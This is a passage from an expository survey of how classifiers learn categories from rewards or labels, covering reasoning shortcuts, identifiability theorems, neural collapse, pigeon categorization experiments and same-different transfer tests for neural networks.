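*Unsupervisedly Learned Representations* (Nissani, 2020) describes a small experiment testing whether such a network can learn from rewards at all. The network had 784 inputs, 300 hidden units and ten outputs, and learned from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It received 1 point for each right answer, 10 points after five right answers in a row, and −5 points for each mistake. A second output estimated future rewards as a baseline.

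The reward-trained network took 880 passes through the data to reach an error rate of 0.4 percent on the training images, while the same architecture trained on labels took 42. On new digits, the reward-trained network made 1.98 percent errors and the label-trained one 2.09 percent, a difference of about 11 images in 10,000, which is too small to rank the two methods. Nissani considers it too early to say whether the large gap in training time reflects a fundamental difference. In theory, training on rewards with ten classes should take around ten times as many passes, though the scoring scheme and step sizes also affect the speed.

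Nissani then trained a similar network on an easier task. It had to "pick" odd digits and "pass" on even ones, and it did so with about 99 percent accuracy. He froze its hidden layer and trained a linear classifier on the activations to name all ten digits. This classifier was right about 72 percent of the time. Nissani calls the result poor and concludes that the network had learned to separate odd from even "but, apparently, not much more".

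If the hidden layer had kept only whether a digit was odd or even, the best possible score would have been about 20 percent, since each group contains five digits. The layer clearly kept much more. But the pixels already contain the information needed to tell individual digits apart, so this doesn't show that the network formed categories for them. Linear classifiers working directly on MNIST pixels usually score around 90 percent, so training on odd and even probably made the ten digits harder to tell apart. The coarseness of the two classes is a more likely cause of this loss than the type of feedback, because with two possible actions, right-or-wrong feedback is as informative as a label.

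Nissani also asks where the rewards come from. When a real cat runs from a dog, its reward is safety, and nobody has to label the dog. In a simulation, the program that gives the rewards must first look up the correct label. The digit experiment therefore required labels, even though the network never received them.

### Rewards for models that already know the classes

In 2025, several groups used correctness rewards to improve vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. *Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with about two billion weights. For each image, the model wrote several answers, each with its reasoning. An answer earned 1 point for the correct class and more for following the required format. Training then made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

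Before training with rewards, the model classified images of flowers, pets, aircraft and cars with an average accuracy of 56.0 percent. With one training image per class, rewards raised this to 80.3 percent, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the correct answer, lowered it to 51.7 percent. With 16 images per class, accuracy was 85.3 percent with rewards and 64.0 percent with supervised fine-tuning.

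Here the poorer feedback produced the better classifier, seemingly reversing the results above, largely because of the model's starting point. Rewards have the strongest effect on a model that is already right about half the time, far above the 0.001 of a network that knows nothing. On the car images, rewards raised the model's accuracy from 56.8 to 93.8 percent with a single example of each class. The model could probably already tell most of the nearly 200 kinds of car apart and learned to use that ability more reliably, since one picture of each seems too little to teach it to recognize them.

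In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, Jungo and Fischer (2025) trained an 11-billion-weight Llama model on ten kinds of scanned documents, such as letters and budgets, using either rewards or supervised learning. They then tested it on six other kinds, including emails and invoices. The reward-trained model was right 78.7 percent of the time, and the supervised model 43.2 percent. No reward had depended on recognizing an invoice, so the reward-trained model must have learned that category during its earlier training.

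The supervised model seems to have become tied to the ten classes it was trained on. When Jungo and Fischer showed it documents from those classes but offered only the other six as options, it still gave the original class 76.8 percent of the time. The reward-trained model did so 9.8 percent of the time. But when both models trained on all 16 classes, the supervised one did better on similar documents, at 85.6 percent against 77.5 percent. It also did better when trained on images and then tested on the documents' extracted text.

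These comparisons change more than the feedback. The reward-trained models wrote out reasoning before answering, and the supervised ones did not. When Jungo and Fischer made their reward-trained model skip the reasoning, its accuracy on the six new classes fell from 78.7 to 58.3 percent, partly because it often stopped following the answer format. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models*, also found that reward training held up better than supervised training on images from a new source. But their reward for open-ended classification gave partial credit for overlapping lists of classes, which is more informative than right-or-wrong feedback. They also began with yes-or-no questions, where learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one.

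Jungo and Fischer acknowledge that the method needs a model that can already produce some correct answers. If every answer to an image is wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that image. Their models had learned from large collections of images and text before they received any rewards, so the results cannot show categories forming from right-or-wrong feedback alone. Nissani's digit network is better evidence of that, although it had only ten classes to learn and saw each image hundreds of times.

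## What perfect accuracy proves about what was learned

Learning theory's guarantees cover only a classifier's accuracy. Two groups of researchers have studied what else must be true of a network that performs as well as possible. Work on reasoning shortcuts shows that a network can get every label right while misidentifying most of what the labels depend on. Work on identifiability shows that, under certain conditions, the best possible classifier must recover the latent variables behind its inputs. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the labels.

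### Right answers from misread digits

Research on reasoning shortcuts comes from neurosymbolic AI, where engineers combine a neural network with a rule they wrote. The network predicts certain properties of the input, such as which digits are in a picture, and the rule computes the label from them. Training usually supplies only the label, so the properties are latent variables. Researchers in this field call them concepts, but not in any of the more demanding senses of the word. Each property has a name and a known place in the rule, so anyone with annotated test images can check whether the network predicts it correctly.

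Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, and a rule adds its readings to determine whether the sum is odd. If the network reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, the answer is always right, because whether the sum is odd depends only on whether each digit is odd. For example, the network reads a 7 and a 4 as 1 and 0, which add up to 1, so the answer is "odd", which is correct for 11. But it reads only the 0s and 1s correctly. If all ten digits are equally common, its label accuracy is 100 percent and its digit accuracy is 20 percent.

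Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) formally define a reasoning shortcut in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. Here g stands for the true values of the properties, α(g) for the values the network reads, and β for the rule. A reasoning shortcut is a reading α that the network can learn, where α(g) ≠ g for at least one g, but β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data. In the example, g = (7, 4) and α(g) = (1, 0), and β gives "odd" for both.

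More data of the same kind would not help. If the network reads both digits in the same way, any reading that maps even digits to even digits and odd digits to odd digits gives perfect labels, and there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, of those. Just as many readings map every even digit to an odd one and every odd digit to an even one, and these also give perfect labels. Only one of the 19,531,250 readings is correct, but even a training set containing every possible pair of digits would not exclude the others, because they all give the same loss.

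The misreading does no harm until somebody uses the network for something else. If engineers replaced the rule with "Is the sum greater than 9?", the network would always answer no, because the largest sum it can reach is 2. It would be right for 55 of the 100 possible pairs. Marconato and colleagues describe a more worrying case, a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. Since both lead to the same action, the car can confuse them and still drive perfectly. If engineers then install its software in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may fail to stop for pedestrians.

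### What rules a shortcut out

The number of shortcuts depends on how much information the label gives. If the label is the sum itself and the training data include pairs of the same digit, a pair of 4s has the label 8, so a network that reads each digit separately must read a 4 as 4 to get the label right. The same is true of every other digit. In 2023, Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks that read each of k items in the same way, and for rules under which k copies of one value never get the same label as k copies of another. As the label error approaches zero, the error in reading the items is at most on the order of the kth root of the label error. For two digits, ignoring constants, a label error of 1 percent allows a reading error of around 10 percent. The odd-or-even task doesn't meet the condition on labels, since two 1s and two 3s both have an even sum.

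Gaps in the training data can bring shortcuts back. Suppose a network is trained on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every wrong reading, because the first new sum determines 5 and the other sums then determine 3, 4 and 2.

The number of shortcuts also depends on the network's design. If the inputs are two bits and the label is whether they differ, Marconato and colleagues count 15 shortcuts for a network that reads both bits together. They count one for a network that reads each bit separately and in the same way. With that shortcut, the network calls every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0.

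When nobody has annotated the properties, engineers can train several networks to high label accuracy and compare their readings. If the task allows no shortcuts, all the networks must agree, so disagreement is a sign that shortcuts exist. Agreement does not rule them out, because the networks may all have found the same one.

### Measured gaps between labels and readings

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, tested how large the gap becomes in practice. One task was to judge whether a four-by-four Sudoku board, filled with handwritten digits from 1 to 4, was valid. An existing method that learns from the board labels alone judged 75.8 percent of boards correctly but read only 31.8 percent of the digits correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

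Swapping all the 1s and 3s on a Sudoku board doesn't change whether it is valid. The same is true of any other swap of digits, so all 24 ways to assign four names to the four digits fit the board labels equally well. No amount of training on valid and invalid boards would therefore teach a network which digit is which, even if it learned to tell the four shapes apart perfectly.

One labeled image of each digit, together with altered copies of it, was enough to break the tie. With the method Galván-López and colleagues propose, digit accuracy rose to 98.6 percent and board accuracy to 89.8 percent. When one component of the method was switched off, though, the network classified 90.0 percent of digits correctly but only 59.9 percent of boards, fewer than the network that had misclassified most digits. A single random error among a board's sixteen digits can make a valid board look invalid,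 whereas consistently swapping two digits cannot.

The idea of using one labeled image per class came from Andolfi and Giunchiglia's *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025). They trained four neurosymbolic systems on pairs of digits labeled with their sum, using only some of the possible pairs. Without digit labels, the systems identified between 3 and 13 percent of digits correctly. Three of the four did worse than random guessing, which can happen when a network consistently mistakes one digit for another.

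Andolfi and Giunchiglia then labeled one image of each digit. Their network represents each image as a point in a space and compares it with the labeled points, called prototypes. The closer an image is to the prototype of a 7, the higher the probability that it is a 7. Digit accuracy rose to 95 to 98 percent, compared with only 33 to 64 percent when the systems were instead pretrained on the same ten images plus more than 150 altered copies. With prototypes, the labeled images affect every later update, but after ordinary pretraining, the updates from unlabeled pairs depend only on the rule and can return the network to a shortcut.

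These gains need some qualification. When Galván-López and colleagues tested one of the prototype systems themselves on combinations of odd and even digits that were absent from training, its digit accuracy varied widely between runs and averaged 85.4 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for their own method. The improvement was small on real driving footage, where Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 images with the reasons for each driving decision. The F1 score for those reasons rose from 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale of 0 to 1, where both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

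It also matters which labels people add. In the task with sums, labeling one example of every digit helped far more than labeling thousands of examples of only two. Labeling every 4 and every 9 in the training data, but no other digits, left the F1 score for digits between 0.01 and 0.22.

### When the network learns the rule as well

In all these systems, people wrote the rule. An ordinary classifier has to learn both what to read from the input and how to turn that into an answer, so it has more ways to be right for the wrong reasons. Researchers call these joint reasoning shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues illustrate them with the odd-sum task and training data that include every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. A network could read even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtract the second from the first. This gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for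 an odd digit followed by an even one, which matches every training label. For the missing combination, it gives −1, which is not a possible answer.

Some of the extra freedom is harmless. A network may internally represent every 2 as 6 and every 6 as 2, and learn a rule that accounts for the swap. It then differs from the intended network only in its names for the values, which researchers can correct by renaming them. But no renaming turns the subtraction rule into addition. Labeling the digits may not prevent a network from learning that rule, since Marconato and colleagues report that such labels can lead to accurate readings without leading to the correct rule.

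Whether the odd-sum network has misread anything also depends on the names given to its outputs. Engineers who meant the outputs to be digits would say that it reads 3 as 1. If an ordinary classifier had the same two internal states, unnamed, we would more naturally say that it had the categories "odd" and "even", which are all the task requires. Perfect accuracy would then be good evidence that it had those two categories, but no evidence that it had categories for the ten digits.

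### How probabilities can reveal latent variables

In the digit tasks, the latent variables determine the label. The identifiability theorems assume instead that the latent variables only make some labels more probable than others, which gives a network much more to learn from.

Suppose people label blurry pictures as cat, car or frog, and their answers depend on two latent variables, furriness and shininess. The score for cat is the picture's furriness, the score for car is its shininess, the score for frog is always 0, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a picture with furriness 0.69 and shininess 0, the probabilities are 0.5 for cat and 0.25 each for car and frog. Cat is twice as probable as frog, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which is the furriness. If you know the exact probabilities for a picture, you can calculate both latent variables.

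A network that minimizes the cross-entropy loss over unlimited data gives exactly these probabilities, so its score for cat must exceed its score for frog by the furriness of the picture. The last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so furriness must also be a weighted sum of those activations, however complicated the earlier layers are. In other words, the last hidden layer contains the latent variables up to a linear map. One unit might hold furriness and another shininess, or one might hold their sum and the other their difference, since the last layer can undo the mixing.

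*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) proves a theorem of this kind for ordinary classification. It assumes that the latent variables of each example form a point on a sphere. Each class has its own direction, and its examples scatter around that direction roughly like a bell curve wrapped onto the sphere. An unknown function turns each point into an image, and different points always produce different images. If there are enough classes and their directions are spread out enough, every network that reaches the lowest possible loss recovers the points up to a linear map.

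The theorem requires the right probabilities, which high accuracy does not guarantee. A network that assigned the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to the blurry picture would still answer "cat", so its accuracy would not change. But the furriness calculated from its scores would be 2.89 instead of 0.69. Plain right-or-wrong rewards cause this problem even with perfect training, because they favor certainty over the true probabilities.

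In simulations that matched the assumptions, Reizinger and colleagues could explain 99.8 percent of the variation in five latent variables from the trained network. With twenty variables, this fell to 82.1 percent. When they kept five variables but packed the examples of each class tightly around its direction, it fell to 65.5 percent, probably because tightly packed classes hardly overlap. Nearly every label is then certain, so the label probabilities contain little information about an example's position within its class.

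### What the labels leave open

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, proved more general results that do not require the latent variables to lie on a sphere. They assume that the label probabilities are the softmax of W\*z, where z is the list of latent variables and W\* is a fixed table of weights. They call such labels log-linear, since the logarithm of the odds between any two classes is a weighted sum of the latent variables. The probabilities depend on n′ independent weighted sums, where n′ is 2 in the example with fur and shine. The last hidden layer has m dimensions.

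If m is at least n′, every network with the lowest possible loss has hidden activations of the form h(z) = Az + ν(z). The term Az is linear in the latent variables and determines the scores. The term ν(z) can be any continuous function that the last layer's weights map to zero, so it does not affect the scores. The proof assumes that training finds a global minimum on unlimited data and that the image determines the latent variables.

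The labels therefore leave several things unconstrained:

- The loss does not determine how the network mixes the relevant variables across its units.
- It does not require the network to keep variables that have no effect on the label, such as the brightness of the picture.
- It does not determine what the network does with dimensions that the last layer ignores. They may hold brightness, a distorted version of furriness, or nothing.

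If the hidden layer has exactly n′ dimensions, it can hold only what determines the probabilities. A network with two units in its last hidden layer that gave perfect probabilities for cat, car and frog would have to discard brightness by that layer. A layer with 512 units could retain brightness, but discarding it wouldn't change the loss.

The number of classes sets another limit. With K classes, the probabilities can depend on at most K − 1 independent combinations of latent variables. Labels for three classes can fix at most two dimensions, and a spam filter's two labels can fix only one, however many emails it is trained on.

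When the hidden layer has fewer than n′ dimensions, it cannot reproduce the probabilities exactly. Zhou and Klindt prove that, except in special cases, the best approximation then uses a nonlinear function of the latent variables, so the layer distorts those variables even if training finds the best solution. They tested this with hidden layers of two to ten dimensions and labels that depended on eight latent dimensions. With fewer than eight hidden dimensions, a network that could map the latent variables nonlinearly came closer to the true probabilities than one restricted to linear maps. With eight or more, both networks matched the probabilities almost perfectly.

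### Conditions for one neuron per variable

Recovery up to a linear map does not give single units that respond to furriness alone. Zhou and Klindt prove that such units emerge under much stricter conditions. The hidden layer must have exactly as many units as there are latent variables, and every variable must affect the label. Neither the variables nor the activations can be negative. Within each class, the variables must be independent and follow exponential distributions, so small values are common and large ones rare. The classes must be equally frequent and, in a technical sense, equally spread out. The total within-class variance of the activations must be fixed, and among the solutions with the lowest loss, training must reach the one with the smallest average squared activation, which they call energy.

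Mixing variables in a unit raises its energy, or average squared activation. If two independent variables are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 within a class, each also has a variance of 1, because the variance of an exponential distribution is the square of its mean. A unit that holds one variable has an average squared activation of 1 + 1 = 2, the variance plus the square of the mean. A unit that holds their sum divided by √2 also has a variance of 1, but its mean is √2, so its average squared activation is 1 + 2 = 3. The means cannot cancel because neither the variables nor the weights can be negative. The lowest-energy solution therefore gives each variable its own unit.

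In simulations, networks with non-negative activations did slowly settle into this arrangement, while networks without that restriction kept the variables mixed. The result held under moderate violations of several of the assumptions, but failed when the latent variables could be negative. Many real properties, such as position left or right of center, would take negative values on their most natural scale.

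Zhou and Klindt also prove that latent variables mixed across units can be calculated individually from the hidden layer if only a few are active in any one example and no two such examples have the same label. This holds even when the variables outnumber the labels' independent dimensions. When they tried to find the variables without knowing them in advance, the correlation with the true ones was about 0.86 if one variable was active at a time, and lower if more were.

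### Neural collapse and what survives within a class

Training often makes a network's activations for different cats more alike, although the theorems suggest they should differ, since one cat may be furrier than another. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described a pattern they named neural collapse, which appears when engineers keep training a network after it already gets every training example right. In the last hidden layer, the activations for all examples of a class converge to the class mean, and the class means become equally distant from one another. With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle.

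With complete collapse, the mean for cats would be as far from the mean for frogs as from the mean for cars, so nothing in that layer would reflect that cats and frogs are both animals. The layer would also represent every cat identically.

The loss function explains much of this. Each training picture usually comes with one label, which the loss treats as certain. A large network can memorize these labels and then lower the loss by pushing the probability of each one towards 1, even for a blurry picture that people would disagree about. If the weights and activations are limited in size, the loss is lowest when the network maps every example of a class to the same point and arranges these points in the one way that best separates the classes. The identifiability theorems describe a network that has learned the true probabilities from unlimited data, so they do not apply to one that has memorized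 its training labels.

In practice, collapse is rarely complete. In 2023, Yongyi Yang, Jacob Steinhardt and Wei Hu tested what remains, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs and trained a network on the five merged labels until its activations seemed to have collapsed. Then they sorted the activations within each merged class into groups, without using the original labels. The groups matched the original ten classes with 93 percent accuracy on test images, so the small remaining differences still reflected a distinction that was not in the feedback.

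Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to name the category of an object in simple images, then tested whether linear probes, which estimate a property from a weighted sum of activations, could recover the object's size, position and orientation. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and true values for probes on the raw pixels and for probes on a trained convolutional network.

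| Images | Property | From pixels | From the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | Size | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| dSprites | Horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D (rendered scenes) | Object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D | Orientation | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| MPI 3D (real photographs) | Horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| MPI 3D (real photographs) | Vertical position | 0.44 | 0.71 |

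Reizinger and colleagues present these results as support for their theorem, but the theorem does not explain them well. The flat shapes come in three kinds, so under the K − 1 limit their labels can fix at most two of the hidden layer's 512 dimensions. A square has the same label wherever it is, so the network doesn't need position to predict the label. Information about position must have survived in the dimensions that the labels don't fix, probably because of the network's architecture and the way training proceeds. The comparison with pixels also doesn't show how much training contributed, since an untrained network might already make some of these properties easier to read. In a separate test on photographs, probes could tell darker images from brighter ones even in untrained networks.

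The hidden layer of Nissani's odd-or-even network also kept more information about individual digits than its feedback required. Networks often keep more information than their labels require, but how much they keep has to be measured in each case.

### Why the two sets of results agree

The results in both bodies of theory depend on whether different values of the latent variables lead to different labels or label probabilities. In the odd-sum task, the pairs (7, 4) and (1, 0) have the same label with certainty, so a network can confuse them without raising its loss. With log-linear labels, any change in a relevant combination of variables changes the probabilities, so a network that confused two values of that combination would have a higher loss. In their work on shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues similarly conclude that a network with the lowest possible loss must read the properties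 correctly if the rule never gives two different readings the same label probabilities.

The two groups also count success differently. If a network calls every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0, a shortcut researcher counts this as a failure, because 0 and 1 have fixed meanings in the rule. An identifiability researcher would count it as a success, because a linear map turns one labeling into the other.

Perfect accuracy is possible in only one of these settings. Softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly 0, so log-linear labels are always partly random, and even the best classifier would be right about the blurry picture only half the time. A network that classifies every new example correctly must be working on a task where the labels are certain, and the theorems of Zhou and Klindt do not apply to such tasks.

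Suppose the people who label pairs in the odd-sum task make a mistake one time in ten, whatever the digits are. The correct answer is then nine times as probable as the wrong one for every pair, so the probabilities depend on a single latent variable, whether the sum is odd. A network that learned these probabilities exactly would have to represent that variable in its last hidden layer, but it could still treat every 7 as a 1, because both are odd.

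## Tests with new stimuli

Training labels can fit several rules, as in the odd-sum task. A transfer test is the most direct way to find out which rule the network learned without looking inside it. A researcher trains the learner on feedback, stops the feedback, and presents items for which the rules give different labels, such as a star in a corner where only moons had appeared.

If a test has two equally common classes and the intended and rival rules disagree on every item, a learner that follows the intended rule scores 100 percent, one that follows the rival rule scores 0, and one that guesses scores about 50. A score well below chance is therefore evidence that the learner follows the rival rule.

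### Pigeons and photographs

Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) describe an earlier experiment in which Herrnstein and Loveland (1964) used rewards to train pigeons to peck a key only when a picture contained people. The birds learned quickly, and they also responded differently to pictures with and without people when the pictures were new to them.

The new pictures showed that the birds had not merely memorized a response to each photograph, but not what they had learned from the photographs. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* describes Fabian Soto and Edward Wasserman's common elements model, in which a picture is a set of visual features. Many members of a category share some of these features, while others belong to a single picture. Reward strengthens the links between features and responses. A new picture of a person then triggers the response through features it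 shares with earlier pictures, without the bird needing any idea of what a person is.

*Mechanisms of object recognition* explains how Soto and Wasserman tested this. A pigeon first has to peck left for some cats and right for others, and likewise for cars. The features that cats or cars share don't predict the correct side, so the bird has to learn each picture separately. The experimenters then drop half the pictures, leaving only cats that go with left and cars that go with right. The bird could now use the shared features to categorize, but it makes no errors because it already knows every answer. If birds learn only from errors, they won't learn the shared features at this stage, and they should do worse on new cats and cars than birds that started with the second task. The review counts these experiments as direct evidence for learning from errors. The star-and-moon network may have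 kept to corners for the same reason.

Other experiments also suggest that pigeons sort by a few features. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) showed pigeons chimeras, pictures that combine parts of different classes, and concluded that the birds probably reduce a complex category to a few visual features. *Categorization*, a review of animal studies, describes pigeons that sorted discs whose stripes differed in width and tilt. Eight birds could sort by one of these properties, and eight others had to combine both. The two groups learned equally fast, so having a simple rule available apparently didn't help.

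This is consistent with pigeons having categories, since they extended their groupings to new members, but it makes transfer to new photographs weak evidence for anything more. A neural classifier also learns from errors, so the same explanation could account for any success it has on new pictures.

### Symmetry, counting and uniformity

A harder test uses new images designed to defeat whatever the network seems to have learned. Yan and Zhou (2017), in *How intelligent are convolutional neural networks?*, did this over several rounds. They took Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and trained it on 8,000 drawings to tell symmetric images from asymmetric ones. It correctly classified 99.9 percent of new drawings of the same kind. Yan and Zhou then altered each training drawing just enough to reverse its class, by erasing part of one side or by mirroring one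 half onto the other. A learner that had only memorized what the drawings looked like would get these wrong.

The network classified 81.3 percent of the altered drawings correctly. It made no errors on the symmetric drawings but labeled 37 percent of the asymmetric ones symmetric. Yan and Zhou then added the altered drawings to the training set and tested the network on a new kind of alteration. Accuracy was 90.9 percent in that round and 98.4 percent in the next. After 40,000 training images, the network made no errors on 8,000 images built from shapes that were not in its training data.

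People needed far fewer examples. Of 15 participants, 13 passed all the tests after seeing between 24 and 300 drawings, and only one needed more than 64. Narrow training data can mislead people too. The two who never found the rule were in a group of seven whose symmetric examples all showed a single connected object, and they guessed properties such as roundness, connectedness and looking like a living thing. All eight people who saw more varied examples succeeded.

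The other tasks used images of several small shapes. In each row of the table, half the images belonged to each class, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| What the network had to detect | Images like the training set | New shapes | Larger shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether every shape is symmetric | 98.4% | 56.6% | 97.5% |
| Whether there are three objects, after training on balls only | 99.98% | 95.6% | 62.5% |
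| Whether there are three objects, after training on balls, squares and triangles | 99.98% | 99.95% | 88.6% |
| Whether all the shapes are of one kind | 99.98% | 73.7% | 86.6% |

The counting results suggest that the network trained on balls alone relied partly on the total area they covered. When the balls were larger than in training, it missed two-thirds of the images that contained three. Three of the larger balls cover about as much of the image as six of the original ones, so relying on area would lead to this mistake. Training on three kinds of shape, with the same number of images, reduced the problem.

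Yan and Zhou concluded that the networks approximated these concepts statistically and lacked real understanding. The table supports this for counting and uniformity, but less clearly for symmetry. The errors that remained after the last round involved small asymmetries, which Yan and Zhou say their human participants also missed when they worked quickly. The gap in the number of examples needed is also hard to interpret, because an adult has seen symmetric objects for decades and probably only needs to work out which familiar property the experimenter has in mind.

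### Same or different

Shared features cannot explain success at judging whether two objects are the same. Any object can appear in a "same" pair or a "different" pair, so no feature of a single object predicts the answer. If a learner can judge pairs of objects unlike any in its training, the common elements model is a much weaker explanation of its success.

Early networks were bad at judging sameness. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained nine small convolutional networks on the 23 problems of the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, whose images show simple closed curves. The networks learned many of the problems about position, such as whether the largest of three objects is in the middle, but did consistently worse on those about sameness. On the hardest of these, the best network was barely above chance after a million images,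 whereas people had learned the same problem from about six.

To check that the curves themselves weren't the cause, Ricci and colleagues made images that each contained two small black-and-white patterns. They labeled every image both for whether the patterns were side by side or one above the other and for whether they were identical. Every network learned the arrangement almost at once. Sameness was harder to learn. With 20 million training images, more than half the training runs on large images never got above chance.

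Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks learned filters that subtract one region of the image from another, so that identical patterns cancel out. Each filter works for only one arrangement of the patterns, and a larger image allows many more arrangements. This fits the finding that enlarging the image made the task harder but enlarging the patterns did not. A network like this has learned to detect when two particular regions match, which falls short of a general idea of sameness.

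Success on these images would have been ambiguous too. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) points out that patterns that differed usually also had different numbers of black pixels. Two different four-by-four patterns of random black and white pixels have the same number of black pixels only about 14 percent of the time. A network that compared only the number of black pixels would therefore be right about 93 percent of the time.

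Larger networks soon solved the original problems. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, and reached high accuracy on all 23 problems with 28,000 training images. But they did not test it on images of another kind, as Nautilus' *Same or different?* noted. Puebla and Bowers (2022) ran such tests in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, and accuracy fell sharply when the new images differed enough from the training images. Puebla told Nautilus that convolutional networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. Funke agreed that the networks had not generalized, but warned against concluding that such networks never could.

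### The same network with different training

Later experiments supported Funke's caution. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, used four kinds of objects: outlined squiggles, handwritten characters, colored and textured shapes, and photographs of everyday objects. They trained networks on 6,400 images of one kind and tested them on unfamiliar objects of all four kinds. Networks that started from random weights did no better than chance on squiggles, even after training on squiggles.

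The best results came from a vision transformer, a network that can compare any two parts of an image from its first layer on. It had been pretrained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match images with their captions. The table shows its median accuracy over five runs. Guessing would again give 50 percent.

| Trained on | Tested on squiggles | On characters | On colored shapes | On photographs |
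|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Colored shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The architecture and pretraining are the same in every row. A researcher who trained the network only on photographs and tested it on squiggles would have reported that it had no general grasp of sameness, while one who did the reverse would have reported that it did. Squiggles have no color or texture, so a network trained on them has to compare shapes. A network trained on photographs can use easier comparisons that don't work on squiggles.

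The networks could still have achieved the results in the first row by matching pixels, because "same" pairs were exact copies. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore tested them on realistic computer-generated scenes, in which two copies of an object stood on a table at different angles and under different light. The CLIP transformers were right on 80 to 90 percent of these without further training. However, one in five runs of the squiggle-trained network generalized much worse than the others, so the outcome depended partly on chance even with identical data. The source of the ability is also hard to identify, because CLIP was pretrained on 400 million captioned images and may have learned something about sameness from phrases such as "two of" before it received any feedback on the task.

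Pretraining turned out to be unnecessary. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) took the kind of small convolutional networks that had failed in early studies and trained them on ten types of shapes. After ordinary training, the networks performed at chance on most types, even types they had trained on. Gupta and colleagues then used meta-learning on the same images. Ordinary training minimizes the total loss Σ Lₜ(φ) over weights φ, where each t is one type of shape. Meta-learning minimizes Σ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)) over starting weights θ, which is the total loss after one correction of size α based on a few examples. Weights that suit only arrows are a bad starting point for polygons, so meta-learning favors weights that reflect what the types have in common.

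When Gupta and colleagues withheld one type of shape from training and tested the network on it, accuracy was around 95 percent for seven of the ten types and lower, but above chance, for the other three. The method normally lets a network practice on a few labeled examples before it answers, so this test is easier than judging new shapes with no practice. Still, the early networks evidently had the capacity to represent sameness, but ordinary training had not led them to do so.

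*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that a network with only four hidden units can judge whether two objects are the same, using a general rule that doesn't refer to any particular object. Suppose a list of numbers describes each object, and the two lists sum to a and b. The network can compute |a + b| − ρ|a − b| and answer "same" if the result is positive. With ρ = 10, two objects that each have a sum of 3 give 6 − 0 = 6, so the answer is "same". Sums of 3 and 1 give 4 − 20 = −16, so the answer is "different". The network errs when different objects have nearly equal sums, but it is right on about 94 percent of random different pairs with ρ = 10, and on over 99 percent with ρ = 100.

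Whether training finds such a rule depends on how much the hidden representations change during training, which Tong and Pehlevan call richness. Engineers can adjust richness by changing the scale of the network's output and the size of the training steps. For a rich network that has seen L different objects, they estimate the accuracy on new ones as ½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2)))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 91 percent for three objects and 97 percent for five, and simulations agreed closely. A network whose representations hardly change can also learn the task, but the number of objects it needs may grow with the square of the length of the lists. On real photographs, where "same" meant belonging to the same class, the richest network did worst, possibly because it overfitted the training images.

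Variety in the training data matters in a similar way. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) tested networks on combinations of shape and color that were absent from training. With eight colors, the networks named the shape correctly much less often than the 33 percent expected from guessing, so they had probably tied shapes to colors. More varied data helped, even with a quarter as many images, but adding more images of the same kind did not. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that varied data also led small networks to learn abstract rules without a special architecture. Networks trained on less varied data first found a statistical solution and developed the abstract one only after a long delay, so a transfer test given too early would have missed it.

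A low score can also reflect a hard test. *GIQ* (2025) tests whether networks can determine if a computer rendering and a photograph show the same solid at different angles. Most networks stayed near chance, and the best two reached 69 and 67 percent, but 42 people averaged only 68 percent on the hard pairs.

### When shape and texture disagree

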